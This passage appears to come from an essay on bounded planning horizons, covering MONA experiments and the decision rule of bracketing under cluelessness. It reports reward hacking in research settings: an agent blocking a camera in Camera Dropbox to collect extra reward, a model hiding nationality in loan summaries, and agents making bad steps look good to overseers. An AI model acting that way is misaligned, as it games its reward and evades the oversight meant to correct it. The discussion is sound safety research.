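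The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn two points by first blocking the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from data released with the original experiments. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward 91.5% of the time. After training with MONA, it never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

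### Who judges the long run

Under MONA, the overseer judges the long-run consequences. In Camera Dropbox, this was easy because the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already solved the task correctly. Heath replaced this ideal overseer with one that had to learn which behavior was good. In the best run, the agent never tampered with the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may simply have needed more training.

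Farquhar and colleagues also found that approval has to be based on foresight rather than observed results. In one version of the loan experiment, they based approval on the decision made by a copy of the model that was no longer learning. The model being trained went back to encoding nationality in its summaries. They suggest that an overseer could consult a prediction market or a research team, but such experts might approve a trick because they correctly predict that it will earn a high reward.

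A competent programmer can judge whether a set of tests will be useful later, but nobody can judge what effects a speed limit will have in 200 years, and a guess may be worse than nothing. In Camera Dropbox, an agent with very noisy approval tampered with the camera more than an agent with no approval, although the agent without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task. This is only a toy problem, but it suggests that overseers should leave the remote future out of their approval if they are clueless about it.

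The case for MONA's short horizon depends on the overseer's ignorance, not the agent's. An overseer who could detect every trick would not need the limit. But if the agent could foresee everything, it would be better at finding tricks that people can't detect, so the case for limiting it would be stronger. The limit may also keep an agent from finding good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a brilliant move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have found it.

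Behavior can still change sharply when designers move the horizon. In the Camera Dropbox environment, agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Requiring more boxes to block the view allowed a longer horizon without tampering, but in a real system nobody knows how many steps the shortest harmful trick takes. Looking further ahead also doesn't always increase the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to get the best possible total, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

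MONA at least makes someone responsible for the long run, because the overseer has to approve each step, much as an official who signs a draft order is responsible for signing it. But the agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look good, and overseers who are clueless about remote effects can't be responsible for them in any useful sense.

### Leaving out what one is clueless about

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use the agent's ignorance to decide which effects to leave out. They assume that agents have imprecise credences. Under their simpler rule, bottom-up bracketing, the agent sets aside every beneficiary for whom it is indeterminate which act is better, and compares the acts' expected value for everyone else.

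They apply this to Mogensen's choice between bednets and a wish for a sick child. In their example, the values are:

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the credence that resources will run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, and p, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, if the donor buys bednets. For future people, the wish has an expected value of 5 and the bednets have an expected value of

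50 − 150p,

which runs from −70 to +20. With everyone included, the wish is worth 6 and the bednets are worth between −60 and +30, so the donor has no verdict. Bracketing sets future people aside and compares 10 with 1, so the donor should buy bednets.

Kollin and colleagues let p run from 0.3 to 0.8 instead. But in that range the bednets are never better for future people than the wish, so the rule would keep future people in the comparison and yield no verdict. Their example works only if the range starts lower.

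Unlike a date cut-off, bracketing selects effects by what the agent knows about them. It counts a nuclear waste leak that geologists can foresee 5,000 years ahead, but drops next year's effects if the reasons about them conflict. Kollin and colleagues think we are generally more clueless about the far future, so they expect bracketing to favor projects with earlier benefits.

### Objections to bracketing

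Bottom-up bracketing can recommend an act that is certain to do less good. Suppose act A gives Ann 1 for certain. It also gives 10 to either Ben or Carl, depending on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Act B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever man would get nothing from A. B always produces 20 in total, compared with 11 for A. But it is indeterminate which act is better for Ben, and likewise for Carl, so the rule sets both men aside and recommends A because it is better for Ann.

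Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which starts from groups instead of individuals. The agent looks for groups whose comparison of totals is determinate, but where adding anyone else would make it indeterminate. If these groups don't favor different options, the agent chooses the option they favor. Ann, Ben and Carl together form such a group, so the agent chooses B. In the bednet example, the only such group is the two children, and the donor still buys bednets.

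Both versions can rank acts in a circle. Suppose three options give one person 2, 1 and 0 for certain. A second person gets 2 or 10 from the first option, 20 or 2 from the second, and 10 or 20 from the third, again depending on an event of unknown probability. The first option beats the second, and the second beats the third, because bracketing sets the second person aside in both comparisons. But the third option beats the first, because it gives the second person at least 8 more, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2.

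An agent with such a ranking might make a series of trades that leaves it with a worse version of what it started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the agent compare whole plans, after discarding those that ordinary expected-value comparison rules out. They admit that this approach may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that would change whom the agent sets aside, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant for clueless agents.

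Acts that change who will exist raise a further problem. Suppose we count a happy life as better for someone than never existing. The happy people who will exist only if the donor buys bednets then form a group for whom bednets are better, and the happy people who will exist only if the donor doesn't buy them form a group for whom the wish is better. If the largest groups conflict in this way, top-down bracketing gives no verdict. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing what happens in regions of space and time instead of what happens to particular people. If it is unclear which act would be better for a region in the year 2300, the agent can set the whole region aside, whoever might live there. This gives the agent more guidance, but people care about regions only because of who lives in them.

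Only ignorance justifies bracketing, since an agent that could foresee everything would set nothing aside. Kollin and colleagues defend bracketing mainly because it matches the common-sense view that people should act on what they know. Hedden, who criticizes a similar principle, objects that reasons can fail to settle a question without being evenly balanced, so a small extra reason needn't decide it. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question by assuming that unsettled reasons still count. Their reply is fair, but a consequentialist who cares about total value has little reason to accept their alternative.

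A small change in the agent's credences can also change the verdict. In the bednet example, if the lowest reasonable value of p is 0.29, top-down bracketing favors bednets. At 0.30 it gives no verdict, and at 0.36 or above it favors the wish. Evidence can reasonably change the verdict, but here the verdict depends on the exact lower end of a range, and people adopt imprecise credences because they can't defend exact figures. Also, nobody is responsible for the effects the donor sets aside, although those effects return to the comparison if better evidence shows which act is better for the people they affect.

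### Sharing responsibility or avoiding the question

The best case for a bound is that no single agent has to look after the whole future. A court, for example, can consider only reasonably foreseeable harm and leave the rest to other institutions. A road planner could count 30 years of effects while a separate agency watches for longer-term dangers and could stop the planner. Later officials will also know more about their own time than anyone does now. An agent with a narrow task is easier to check, and may have less reason to gather resources for distant purposes. An unlimited horizon would not make a clueless agent wiser, and errors in its value estimate might determine its actions.

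The argument against a bounded horizon is that dividing responsibility works only if someone else is responsible for the later effects. Suppose a thousand agencies each approve a project that yields +5 within their horizon and −8 afterwards. Each does its job correctly, but together they cause a net loss of 3,000. If no other institution counts the later effects, the horizon only keeps the loss out of the agencies' reports. The people who bear it may not have been born when the agencies decided, and so could not have objected.

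Even a good division of responsibility can't settle a conflict between considerations that nobody knows how to weigh. If the drafting agent passes Greaves's problem to an official, the official is clueless instead. Passing it on still has some value, because the official can admit to being clueless, choose a policy that is easier to reverse, or ask for more evidence, while a planner with precise credences would carry on without noticing the problem. But these choices also have remote effects, so the official can't show that any of them has the best total consequences.

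Choosing a bound also has long-run consequences. Designers who want the best total consequences have to compare the long-run results of building an agent with a 30-year horizon and one with a 300-year horizon, and they are probably clueless about which would be better. If their aim is nearer, such as stopping an agent from writing useless tests, they can compare horizons by experiment.
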